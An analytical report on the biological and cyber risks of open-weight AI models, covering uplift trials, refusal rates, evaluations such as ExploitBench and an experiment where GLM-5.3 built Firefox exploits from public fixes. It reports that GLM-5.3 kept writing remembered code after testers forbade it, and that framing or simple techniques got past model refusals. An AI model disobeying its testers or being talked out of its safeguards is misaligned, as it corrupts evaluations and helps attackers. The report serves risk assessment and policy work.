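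The computer study has weaknesses that the laboratory trial avoided. Its results on the written questions come from only ten people, some participants had experience of testing AI models, and a few found published questions online. Participants also knew whether they had a model, as they did in the laboratory trial. These weaknesses probably don't explain a fivefold difference on the virology questions, but an attacker needs more than correct answers.

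### Models released in 2026

Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR, but developers now replace their models every few months. METR expects later trials to be quicker because researchers have learned how to run them. Reflection AI says it has begun laboratory trials for its more capable models, but the trials are at an early stage.

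Reflection has published a small planning exercise in which twenty people without scientific training had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, using either Kimi K3 or an early version of Beam. A specialist marked the plans, but nobody tested them. Nine of the ten people with Beam and eight of the ten with Kimi K3 scored zero. The average score was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3, but one person's score of 56 made up about 85% of the Kimi K3 group's total.

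The exercise can't support Reflection's conclusion that neither model gives novices material help, because it had no comparison group working with the internet alone. The one high score also deserves more attention than the median of zero, since an attack takes only one capable group. With one high scorer in ten, the true rate could be under 1% or over 40%, and it would take a much larger exercise to tell which.

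Open-weight models also vary in how readily they answer dangerous questions. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded GLM-5.2 and asked it a private set of sensitive biology questions. The model refused more often than the other Chinese models tested, but much less often than the American ones, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Known tricks for getting around refusals often made its answers less detailed. CAISI scored whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but did not check whether the answers were correct.

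Reflection's figures show a similar spread. On 398 high-risk biology requests that a model should refuse, Muse Glimmer refused 77.1%, Beam 64.6% and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B 61.3%. None of the other ten open-weight models refused more than 35.9%. All thirteen answered at least 97% of harmless requests, so a developer can make a model refuse more dangerous requests without making it much less useful to biologists. Refusals help against casual misuse, but as CAISI points out, people who run a model themselves can remove them. The risk then depends on what the model learned in training, which the developer can limit by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data.

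Anthropic has published stronger conclusions about its closed models than any of the trials would support on their own. In June 2026 it judged that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*, the related Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, published in September, concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also concludes, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

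Anthropic is judging its own products here, and because it sells closed models, it has something to gain if people believe that such abilities need safeguards. But this position also puts it at a disadvantage, because its filters hinder legitimate biologists, whose access it wants to widen. The judgements matter for open release because open-weight models have been matching the general ability of closed ones within months. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as a closed model from six months earlier. On Raschka's index, the best open-weight model in early December 2026 was about three months behind. It is less clear whether the gap is the same in biology.

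Anthropic's mention of well-resourced attackers also raises the question of whether researchers have tested the right people. The essay *LLMs didn’t help novices build viruses* argues that help for experts matters more than help for novices, and will come first. Arithmetic can support the first claim. Suppose, with invented figures, that an untrained person has a one in 100,000 chance of making a weapon and a trained biologist has a one in 100 chance. If a model doubles both chances, its help to one malicious biologist adds as much expected harm as its help to a thousand malicious novices. Hong and colleagues tested only novices, and no published laboratory trial seems to have measured how much models help trained people.

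The human trials all tested general models, so they don't measure how much specialised biological design models add. These models learn from DNA or protein data instead of ordinary text, and they could matter most to skilled groups that want to alter a pathogen. SecureBio's tests now include tasks in which a general model has to design proteins with such tools, or train a new one from published research, so a general model might eventually let people without that expertise use them.

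### How bad would it be, and how many would try?

The forecasting study provides the most useful estimates of severity. Parry and colleagues asked 30 people with a record of accurate predictions, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists how likely it was that humans would cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more. The median fell to 0.2% after they learned the results of the laboratory trial.

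Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters how their forecast would change if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with models and only 5% without. The median rose to 0.7%, a little more than double the original forecast, even though the success rate with models was five times the rate without. Presumably the forecasters thought that most people would still lack the materials or intent, or fail at other steps of an attack. They did not expect a trial to show such a large effect soon. Their median forecast was that 7% of the model group would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat, but they made these forecasts before anyone had shown how much of the 2025 failure came from bad advice.

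The rise in annual risk from 0.3% to 0.7% adds roughly $4 billion a year to the expected loss (0.4 percentage points multiplied by $1 trillion). The true figure could be much larger, since $1 trillion is the smallest loss that counts and a severe pandemic could cost many times more. But the whole amount shouldn't be attributed to one release, because the forecasters were imagining a world in which models in general, including closed ones, had become that helpful, and their definition of a human-caused outbreak also covers laboratory accidents.

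No one has a reliable count of the people who would try. Anthropic cites the US government's 2026 threat assessment as evidence that malicious actors interested in such weapons exist, along with several likely state programmes, but this does not show how many people would try. Models could also change the number. In the computer study, people with models were more confident at every stage than those without, and when they said they were completely certain, they were right less than half the time. Some people might therefore attempt an attack because a model had made it look easier than it was. Longer experience may have the opposite effect, since laboratory participants' belief that the models were helping them declined between the second week and the eighth.

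Without knowing how many people try to cause an epidemic, we can't use the forecast to work out how much models help each of them. If ten people tried each year, models would have to raise each person's chance of success by one in 2,500 to add 0.4 percentage points to the yearly risk. If a thousand tried, an increase of one in 250,000 would be enough. A trial with 153 participants could not detect either increase.

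## How good are downloadable models at computer attacks?

Researchers can test a model's hacking ability by having it carry out an attack, which would be far too dangerous in biology. They set up computers with known weaknesses, tell the model to break in, and check whether it succeeds. So there is much more direct evidence about what open-weight models can do in cybersecurity than in biology, and most of it comes from government institutes and outside companies, not from the developers.

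### What the tests measure

Many tests use short tasks that each isolate one skill. AISI compares models on 70 such tasks, including finding flaws in programs, breaking weak encryption, and working out what a program does without seeing its source code. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, while eight usually require ten or more years of experience. A model gets five attempts at each task and can use up to 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt. Testers can run short tasks in large numbers, so the averages are fairly reliable. But testers give the model a problem they know has a solution, whereas a real attacker would have to find such a problem first.

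Simulated networks test whether a model can keep a long attack going. One of AISI's, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires a sequence of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't cover getting in. The network has no defenders or security software, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. The builders also made sure that a full takeover is possible, which may not be true of a real company's network.

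In other tests, a model has to build an exploit, a program that uses a flaw in other software to make that software do something it shouldn't. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, has 41 such tasks, each based on a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model receives the flawed version and the published fix, and scores up to 16 points depending on how much control its exploit gains. An exploit earns all 16 if it can run any code the attacker chooses. The tests run V8 on its own, without the other protections that surround it in a browser.

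### The comparison of July 2026

Testers often summarise their results as a lag, the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. On AISI's short tasks, it did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as the best closed models from four months earlier, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On the 32-step network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier.

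AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months. In its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. The narrowing is plausible, but the new figure comes from only two open-weight models. AISI also considers the network result weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer networks to test on. When a model stalls partway through a network, testers can't tell whether it lacks the skill for the next step or has lost track of its plan. GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro also matched only closed models from before the large jumps in cyber ability in April 2026, and AISI warned that its result didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps.

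The open-weight models were also much cheaper. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

| Closed model | Cost per task | Open-weight model | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 |

A full-length run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and someone who runs a model on rented or purchased machines may pay more or less. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 71 times for the price of one Opus run, though the extra attempts help little if the model always gets stuck in the same place.

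CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in the same month and agreed with AISI's shorter figure. It combined several tests into one score, adjusted statistically for the difficulty of each task, and found GLM-5.2 about equal to Opus 4.6. The newest closed models were well ahead of both. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% of the possible points, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview, one of the closed models behind the April jump, scored 57.2%. On a set of 285 hacking puzzles, GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 70.5%.

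CAISI also found that the model's refusals depended heavily on how a request was presented. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused during ten exploit-building tasks, which involved the same work a security researcher does. An attacker can leave out the malicious purpose, so these refusals provide little protection even before anyone alters the model.

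### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Open-weight models improved quickly over the summer. In a joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole network in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it access. It was weaker at building exploits. It scored 32% on ExploitBench and never managed to run code of its choice, which the best closed models did on about 20 of the 41 tasks.

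Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, two months after GLM-5.2. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company had trained it to find flaws using cyber tasks in controlled environments, and held back the weights for two weeks. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute then tested both models on ExploitBench, where GLM-5.3 averaged 8.34 points out of 16 and GLM-5.2 3.37. GLM-5.3 reached the highest of five levels of control on eight tasks, while GLM-5.2 never did. On seven of those eight, GLM-5.3 could run any code. The whole set of tasks cost about $679, or $16.57 each.

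Both models were built on the same base model, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), so the improvement must have come mostly from further training. This matters for release decisions because anyone with the weights of a moderately capable model can also train it further. Few attackers have Z.ai's staff or computing power, but a well-funded group might achieve some of the same improvement, and tests of the model as released would not show how much.

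The Japanese institute at first got the opposite result, with GLM-5.3 averaging only 0.61 points, far below its predecessor. The model had never submitted an exploit for scoring on 32 of the 41 tasks. The testers then changed three settings that governed how it received its instructions and its own earlier reasoning, and its score rose almost fourteenfold. They don't know how much each change contributed. A low score may therefore reflect the testers' set-up more than the model's ability, and attackers can keep adjusting their own set-up until an attack works.

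Remembering training data can push scores in the opposite direction. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in publicly available code. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had used code it remembered from training, as Pogorelec reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). It repeatedly wrote out remembered code even when Irregular forbade it. Closed models also rely on memory, so this may not distort comparisons between models much. But these tests are a poor guide to how well a model would find flaws in code it has never seen. ExploitBench has a similar weakness, since explanations of the flaws it includes and their fixes were already public.

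Remembered code helps less in Irregular's simulated attacks, which require a model to choose a route through a network, recover from mistakes and coordinate work on several machines. GLM-5.3 refused none of the 13 scenarios and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. GLM-5.2 had solved no challenges in the suite described in Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, though it often got through the early stages. GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

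Anthropic's researchers reached the most worrying conclusion about GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compare it to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected defenders because it could build complete exploits without human help. They found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic has a commercial interest here too, but the paper's main point has support from CAISI, which has no product to sell and had already judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work.

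### Why estimates of the lag differ

*Open-weight models*, a page by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber ability. Other tests suggest a lag of four to eight months. The lags for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.2 in the table come from comparing release dates.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
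|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks (AISI) | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Combined cyber score (CAISI) | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 32-step network (AISI) | Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Exploit building (Fasano and colleagues) | Mythos Preview, nearly | 4 months or slightly more |
| GLM-5.3 | Index of about 15 tests (Epoch AI) | Best of early 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Multistage scenarios (Pogorelec) | GPT-5.2 | About 8 months |

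Part of the variation comes from the kind of task. Open-weight models seem closest to the frontier on self-contained problems and furthest behind on long attacks, where one early mistake can ruin the rest. A developer can also train a model for one kind of task, as Z.ai did with finding flaws, without improving it as much at others.

This can't be the whole explanation, because most of the tests in Epoch AI's index also measure exploit building, but its estimate of the lag is longer than the roughly four months between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview. The uneven progress of closed models may account for some of the difference. Epoch AI calculates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. Suppose the best closed model scored 50 in February and a new one scored 80 in April. An open-weight model that scores 80 in August has a lag of four months. One that scores 78 in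 August would be almost as useful to an attacker, but its lag would be six months, counted from February, because it hasn't matched the April model.

The estimated lag also depends on the starting date. Most estimates count from when a developer announced or released the closed model, but Mythos Preview was at first available only to selected partners. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, but a company without access to the closed model could use that time only to strengthen its ordinary security.

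A reasonable overall estimate of the lag in cyber ability for late 2026 is about half a year, with a shorter lag for exploit building. That is somewhat longer than the lag in general ability, which Epoch AI measured at an average of four months in the first part of 2026. AISI's finding that the cyber lag had narrowed since 2025 may no longer hold after the jump in April, because Epoch AI's later estimate is at the upper end of AISI's range.

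### The Firefox experiment

Tests on known flaws can't show whether an open-weight model threatens software that people are using now. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI tried to find out using GLM-5.3 and the current version of Firefox, a browser with about 200 million users. They focused on the patch gap, the time between the publication of a security fix and its arrival on users' machines. Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so anyone can see a fix before most users have it. Since a fix can reveal the flaw it repairs, attackers have a short period to exploit it. Until recently, turning a fix into an exploit took a skilled person a good deal of time, and few attackers managed it.

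GLM-5.3 produced a working attack on all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. It worked offline and used only information that was public when each version was released. An attacker could have read files on a user's computer once the user opened the attacker's web page. The model had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest success took 12 hours. Neither Z.ai nor any other company that hosted the model interfered. Ament and colleagues had described the work as a security exercise, but otherwise they behaved as an attacker would.

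Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but the researchers spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox project, including preliminary tests and building a realistic environment. That is at least $16,700 for each of the six versions. A beginner working alone would be unlikely to spend that much. A criminal group might, particularly if it expected to attack every new version. If anyone published or sold the finished set-up, later users would pay closer to $1,000.

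The model succeeded six times out of six, but the successes weren't independent of one another, because the attacks on the most recent versions all relied on the same additional flaw, which was not public. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, and they expect the fix to make further attacks of this kind harder. The experiment therefore shows that an open-weight model could defeat a major browser for several weeks in autumn 2026, but not how often the same approach would work now.

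The researchers also spent about $100,000 trying to attack Chrome in a similar way, but failed. GLM-5.3 had taken control of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, on several ExploitBench tasks, so the failure suggests that controlling one component falls far short of controlling the whole browser. Ament and colleagues don't regard the failure as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because an attack might succeed with better instructions or a better model.

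Software makers can reduce the danger by narrowing the patch gap. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, though a week is still much longer than the model needed. Developers can also keep fixes private until they release them to users. Keeping source code secret gives less protection than it used to, since Anthropic has shown that Mythos can learn about flaws from Windows updates without it. Ament and colleagues haven't tested whether open-weight models can do the same.

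An open-weight model stronger than GLM-5.3 may already exist. Ament and colleagues wrote in late October that early test results suggested Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were due in early November, might be better at this kind of work. The joint British and American assessment covered only its predecessor, Kimi K3. GLM-5.3's results are therefore best read as a minimum for what the best open-weight models could do in December 2026. Anyone with enough computing power can run a model that builds working exploits for some flaws in widely used software and sometimes completes a multistage attack on an undefended network.

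### From a working exploit to actual damage

An exploit does no harm until someone uses it against a victim. With an attack like the one on Firefox, a criminal would have to get people to visit the web page before their browsers updated, find something valuable among their files, use any stolen passwords before the victims or their banks noticed, and get the money out without being traced. Ament and colleagues tested none of these steps. Someone attacking a company also has to find a way in and then profit from the access. AISI's network test starts with the way in already supplied and ends before the attacker would try to profit.

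Failed attempts are also riskier against real defenders. Kimi K3 could fail nine times on the simulated network and still count as having completed it. In a real company, any of those failures might have alerted the staff, who could then have closed the route that the tenth attempt used. A 10% success rate in the simulation therefore probably means a lower rate against a company that watches its network. The rate may be about the same against a company that doesn't, and an attacker whose runs cost little can try many such companies.

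The remaining steps hold back some attackers more than others. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe describes a criminal economy in which specialists sell access to networks, payment channels and attack tools. Saxe argues that no single task limits most of this economy, but models running privately could transform it by helping with many tasks at once. A group that already knows how to collect a ransom could use a cheap exploit immediately. A beginner with the same exploit would still have to buy or learn the rest, and would have many more chances to get caught.

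## Did cyberattacks rise after release, and do defenders gain as much?

At the end of August 2026, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, the first model anyone could download that built exploits nearly as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. People had argued since April about what would happen when such a model became public. The few months since the release are the first real test of their forecasts.

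### What each side predicted

Many of the forecasts date from the week in April when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Nathan Lambert (2026), an AI researcher who favours open models, quotes several in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model. Anthropic wrote that the fallout from the spread of such abilities "could be severe". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought the model would let attackers find unknown flaws in almost all software, and that chaos would follow.

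Lambert disagreed that same week in *Interconnects*, a newsletter and podcast, calling the reaction "misguided open-weight fearmongering" and complaining that it lumped together too many unknowns.

Others expected a gradual worsening. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, had already judged it highly likely, in a forecast for the years to 2027, that AI tools would enable more states and other groups to break into networks. Saxe, writing about the weaker GLM-5.2, also expected models to run long investment and romance scams in convincing local language, with little human supervision. Steady growth in ordinary crime is much harder to notice than a sudden disaster, and harder still to trace to one model.

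### The record from September to December

An early sign came in September, when attackers began exploiting a critical flaw in GitLab one day after it was disclosed (Arghire, 2026, *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure*). Many companies use GitLab to store their source code.

In October so many serious flaws came to light within about a week that people called it "Black October". The most important were two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind much of the web. They let an attacker run code on someone else's server, and The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026) rates their severity 9.2 out of 10. According to the software developer Drew Silcock's *Is this the new cyber normal?* (2026), two security companies, Calif and Wiz, had each found the flaws and meant to keep them secret until a fix was ready. News leaked, and the PHP developers brought the fix forward by a day,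 to 21 October, but attackers were using the flaws before it came out. Silcock cites an estimate that the flaws affected more than 70% of the internet. The organisations affected included the Wikimedia Foundation, much of the British government and Japanese banks. In the same month GitLab fixed a flaw of the maximum severity that had been present in 12 years of releases, according to The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026).

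The NCSC published its annual review on 3 November, and its head, Richard Horne, warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents over the coming months. But *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws being found. The review, which includes NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), was also weak evidence about whether GLM-5.3 increased attacks, because it covers the year to 31 August, which ended within days of the model's release.

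But three weeks later, on 24 November, the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, with organisations in several sectors reporting incidents (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Both statements can be true. If criminals swap their old tools for AI, attacks with AI will rise even if the total does not. Or the total may have risen, and the NCSC may have heard about it only as victims discovered and reported the break-ins.

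On 5 December the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned of automated campaigns against critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, with government and law enforcement among the targets. "Super intelligence" is the US government's official term for AI, by presidential order. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) reports that the FBI did not name the attackers or the American agencies they targeted. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects American civilian networks, said that week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks made with automated AI tools.

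Together, these sources make it likely that AI-assisted attacks increased in the autumn. But they contain little information about how much money was lost, which we need to calculate expected harm.

### Which models did the attackers use?

Many of the attacks used what the NCSC calls agentic offensive frameworks. These programs, built for authorised security testing, let an AI model carry out a long series of attack steps with little supervision. According to Martin, the NCSC thinks attacks have become cheaper largely because attackers can combine the frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to closed models, so an investigator who finds traces of a framework still doesn't know whether the attacker used an open or a closed model.

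In Black October, defenders at Calif and Wiz used two closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, to find the PHP flaws. The emergency that followed did not require an open-weight release. The attackers who exploited the flaws could have used any model, or none, and capable open-weight models were available to them even before GLM-5.3. In June, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) agreed with the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance that it was no longer possible to keep powerful offensive AI from malicious users, because freely available models had closed the gap with the frontier.

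Publicly reported cyberattacks probably understate the role of open-weight models. A company that sells a closed model can publish the abuse it finds in its records, but Z.ai has no such records for downloaded copies of GLM-5.3, and victims see only the traffic that reaches their networks. The lack of a well-known attack attributed to GLM-5.3 is therefore weak evidence that nobody has used it in an attack.

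The NCSC dates the rise from September, which fits a contribution from GLM-5.3 but also other explanations. Kimi K3 had been available since July, the frameworks were spreading, and resold access to closed models kept improving as the models did. The NCSC's wording makes it reasonable to believe that open-weight models caused part of the rise, but nobody has published a figure for how much.

The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses attackers exploited were new. This counts against the forecast that criminals would soon be using a stock of unknown flaws in everything. A hospital suffers just as much when an intruder uses a known weakness, but the finding suggests that much of the autumn's damage did not require a model as good as GLM-5.3. If attackers mostly need a cheap way to try thousands of known weaknesses, weaker models that were already public could carry out many of the attacks.

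### Would an openly released Mythos have been tolerable?

Lambert made the boldest claim about the autumn in *GLM-5.3*, which Blanco (2026) dates to 6 October. Lambert argued that the model had been public for over a month with little public evidence that much had changed, so the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview itself had been released as an open-weight model in April. Lambert expected that such a release would have led to more incidents, which would be bad for society, but thought they would accelerate existing trouble rather than create a new level of risk. People warning about open models had in effect made a testable prediction, and Lambert thought it would soon be proved wrong.

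Black October began within two weeks, and critics quickly pointed this out. Some also objected that people in AI safety had never predicted a true disaster, so Lambert looked for the April quotations. Wiblin's quotation, at least, supports Lambert's memory of the debate, but Anthropic's was more guarded.

A bigger problem with the argument is that Lambert inferred what would have happened in April from what happened in September, after defenders had spent nearly five months using Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws. An open release in April would have given attackers the same tool before defenders had done any of that work. GLM-5.3 was also slightly weaker than Mythos Preview. And a month is a short time to look for damage, since an intruder may stay in a network for weeks before stealing anything, and the victim may take even longer to notice.

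On 30 October Lambert revised part of the claim. Lambert wrote that most of it still stood, but that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for a forced and expensive change in how the whole industry handles software, and that those who had soberly predicted a period of instability deserved more credit. Lambert admitted to being nervous about the rest, but fairly pointed out that the chaos had so far been confined to people who run large digital products. Emergency repairs had strained security teams, but public infrastructure had not collapsed.

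As of early December, "acceleration" describes the record better than "disaster" or "little has changed". This supports Lambert on the size of the effect over three months. It does not show how an April release would have gone, and the NCSC reported a marked rise after Lambert's revision.

### When better tools favour the defender

Whether a stronger model helps attackers or defenders more may depend on how strong it already is. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued this in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (*Journal of Strategic Studies*, 2019). They found that when both sides of a conflict invest more, the extra investment sometimes helps the attacker at first and the defender later, and they gave the search for software flaws as one example.

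A simple model with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders are equally likely to find each one. Defenders repair every flaw they find, so attackers can use only the flaws they find that defenders miss. If each side finds 10% of the flaws, attackers have about nine to use (100 × 10% × 90%). If each side finds half, attackers have about 25. But if each side finds 90%, attackers are back to about nine, because defenders have repaired all but about ten of the flaws.

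That result assumes that everyone installs the repairs. The last column of the table gives the average number of flaws that work against a user if only 60% of users install them.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if everyone installs repairs | Usable flaws if 60% install them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 50% | 25 | 35 |
| 90% | 9 | 41 |
| 99% | 1 | 40 |

The defenders' late advantage almost disappears when users install repairs slowly. At 99%, users who install repairs promptly face one flaw, while those who don't face 99. Reality is probably somewhat worse, because a published repair can reveal a flaw that attackers would not have found themselves.

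The model also assumes that the two sides search independently. If both use the same AI model, they will tend to find the same flaws, so it matters a great deal who looks first. For this reason, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to trusted defenders through Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers could obtain a comparable model. An open release gives both sides the model at the same time. An attacker can use a flaw the day they find it, while a defender has to write a fix, test it and get it to users.

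However, Glasswing helped only the defenders Anthropic chose. A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program may not be among them, but can download GLM-5.3.

Defenders also have to repair the flaws they find. Silcock notes that an audit paid for by a German public fund found one of the two PHP flaws in 2024. The developers left it because they had more urgent problems, couldn't agree on a repair, and nobody could work out how to exploit it. AI models then worked out how. Every project with a list of old, theoretical flaws now has to treat them as real, and the 10,000 Glasswing findings protect people only where someone has repaired the flaw and users have installed the update.

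Software seems to be on the rising part of the curve. Horne said that developers had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month in the core of Linux, the operating system on most servers, and that large companies were fixing hundreds in a single update. If the supply of flaws were running out, these numbers should be falling. Lambert expects the rise to take a long time to level off. The NCSC's two judgements about the balance between attackers and defenders also fit this picture. David Chismon, one of its technology chiefs, expects AI to help attackers more in the short term. The annual review argues that the "structural advantage" stays with defenders, because they own the systems and can change them, but that they will get this advantage only with investment and discipline.

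How far the curve comes down depends on things outside the model. Programmers write new code with new flaws every day, and Horne complained about organisations that keep running old systems that their makers no longer repair.

Many weaknesses can't be fixed for everyone at once. The NCSC gives the examples of a forgotten key and an unprotected connection between programs, either of which an attacker's AI can now find in minutes. The FBI describes attacks that combine several small errors in how an organisation has set up its systems. A repair by the PHP developers protects millions of sites, whereas a council that finds its own forgotten key protects only itself. Much of what attackers exploited this autumn has to be fixed by each organisation separately, so the strongest argument in favour of software's defenders applies to only part of the problem.

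### Can defenders use the same models?

When OpenAI accidentally breached Hugging Face's systems, the hosting company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can then stop millions more.

Open weights have practical advantages in such an emergency. Someone analysing an attack has to show the model hostile code and ask how it works, and a closed model's filters may block the request. The Next Web reports that the non-profit SaferAI could not finish its cyber test on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently, whereas GLM-5.2 refused nothing. Those refusals would have stopped a defender whom Anthropic had not vetted as well as a criminal. A company that runs its own model also avoids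 sending details of its weaknesses to an outside firm while it is under attack. Developers have started to publish open models specifically for defence, such as Cisco's Antares, which searches code for flaws.

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks Delangue's claim is overstated, because attackers adapt faster. A ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, and a hospital can't. In *One does not simply defend agentically*, the NCSC makes the narrower point that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers, though it thinks they can still do much with it. A likely reason is that mistakes hurt defenders more. An attacker's model can fail a hundred times at a cost of a few dollars. If a hospital's model wrongly flags a server as under attack and switches it off, the hospital loses the use of that server, as it might in a real attack.

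Well-funded defenders are adapting. The British government planned Project DROMOS as a four-week pilot of AI models on its own networks, then expanded it to live systems, where the models found hundreds of possible security problems, some of them critical. The government has set aside £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy, and £60 million for the first phase of a national network of defensive AI agents. The NCSC also finds that the current attack frameworks are noisy and therefore easy to detect, although it warns that future ones may be quieter.

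Hugging Face is an unusually favourable case for defence because it has many people who know how to run a model. A small clinic can also download GLM-5.2, but it has no one to operate it. The gains from defence therefore go first to organisations with security staff, while those without bear more of the losses. The total gains and losses can nearly cancel out even when the clinic is much worse off. Security companies can narrow this gap by building models into products that clinics already buy, but that takes time.

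### Why disease is harder to defend against

Nobody can immunise the whole world overnight against an engineered disease. Defenders have to stop the attacker from getting materials, detect the outbreak early, or protect people while scientists develop a vaccine. Each of these depends mainly on factories, laboratories and laws, so publishing a better model helps defenders only indirectly.

DNA synthesis screening is the defence most like a software update. A company that makes DNA to order compares each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. These checks work the same way whether the customer had help from an open model, a closed one or a textbook, so they are especially valuable once a developer has released a model openly and can no longer monitor its users.

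Companies can also improve screening quickly. In a 2025 *Science* study by Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere, AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins often got past screening programs. The researchers warned the programs' makers before publishing, and the updated programs caught an average of about 97% of the versions most likely to work. A screening company can install such an update without waiting for millions of users to do the same.

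Not every supplier of synthetic DNA screens its orders. An industry group whose members promise to screen says they account for roughly 80% of the world market, but customers can buy from other suppliers. When researchers at MIT tested 38 suppliers in 2023, 36 shipped material that they should have questioned. American rules issued in 2024 applied only to buyers with federal research money, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace them. A law that covered every supplier would help more than further improvements to screening software.

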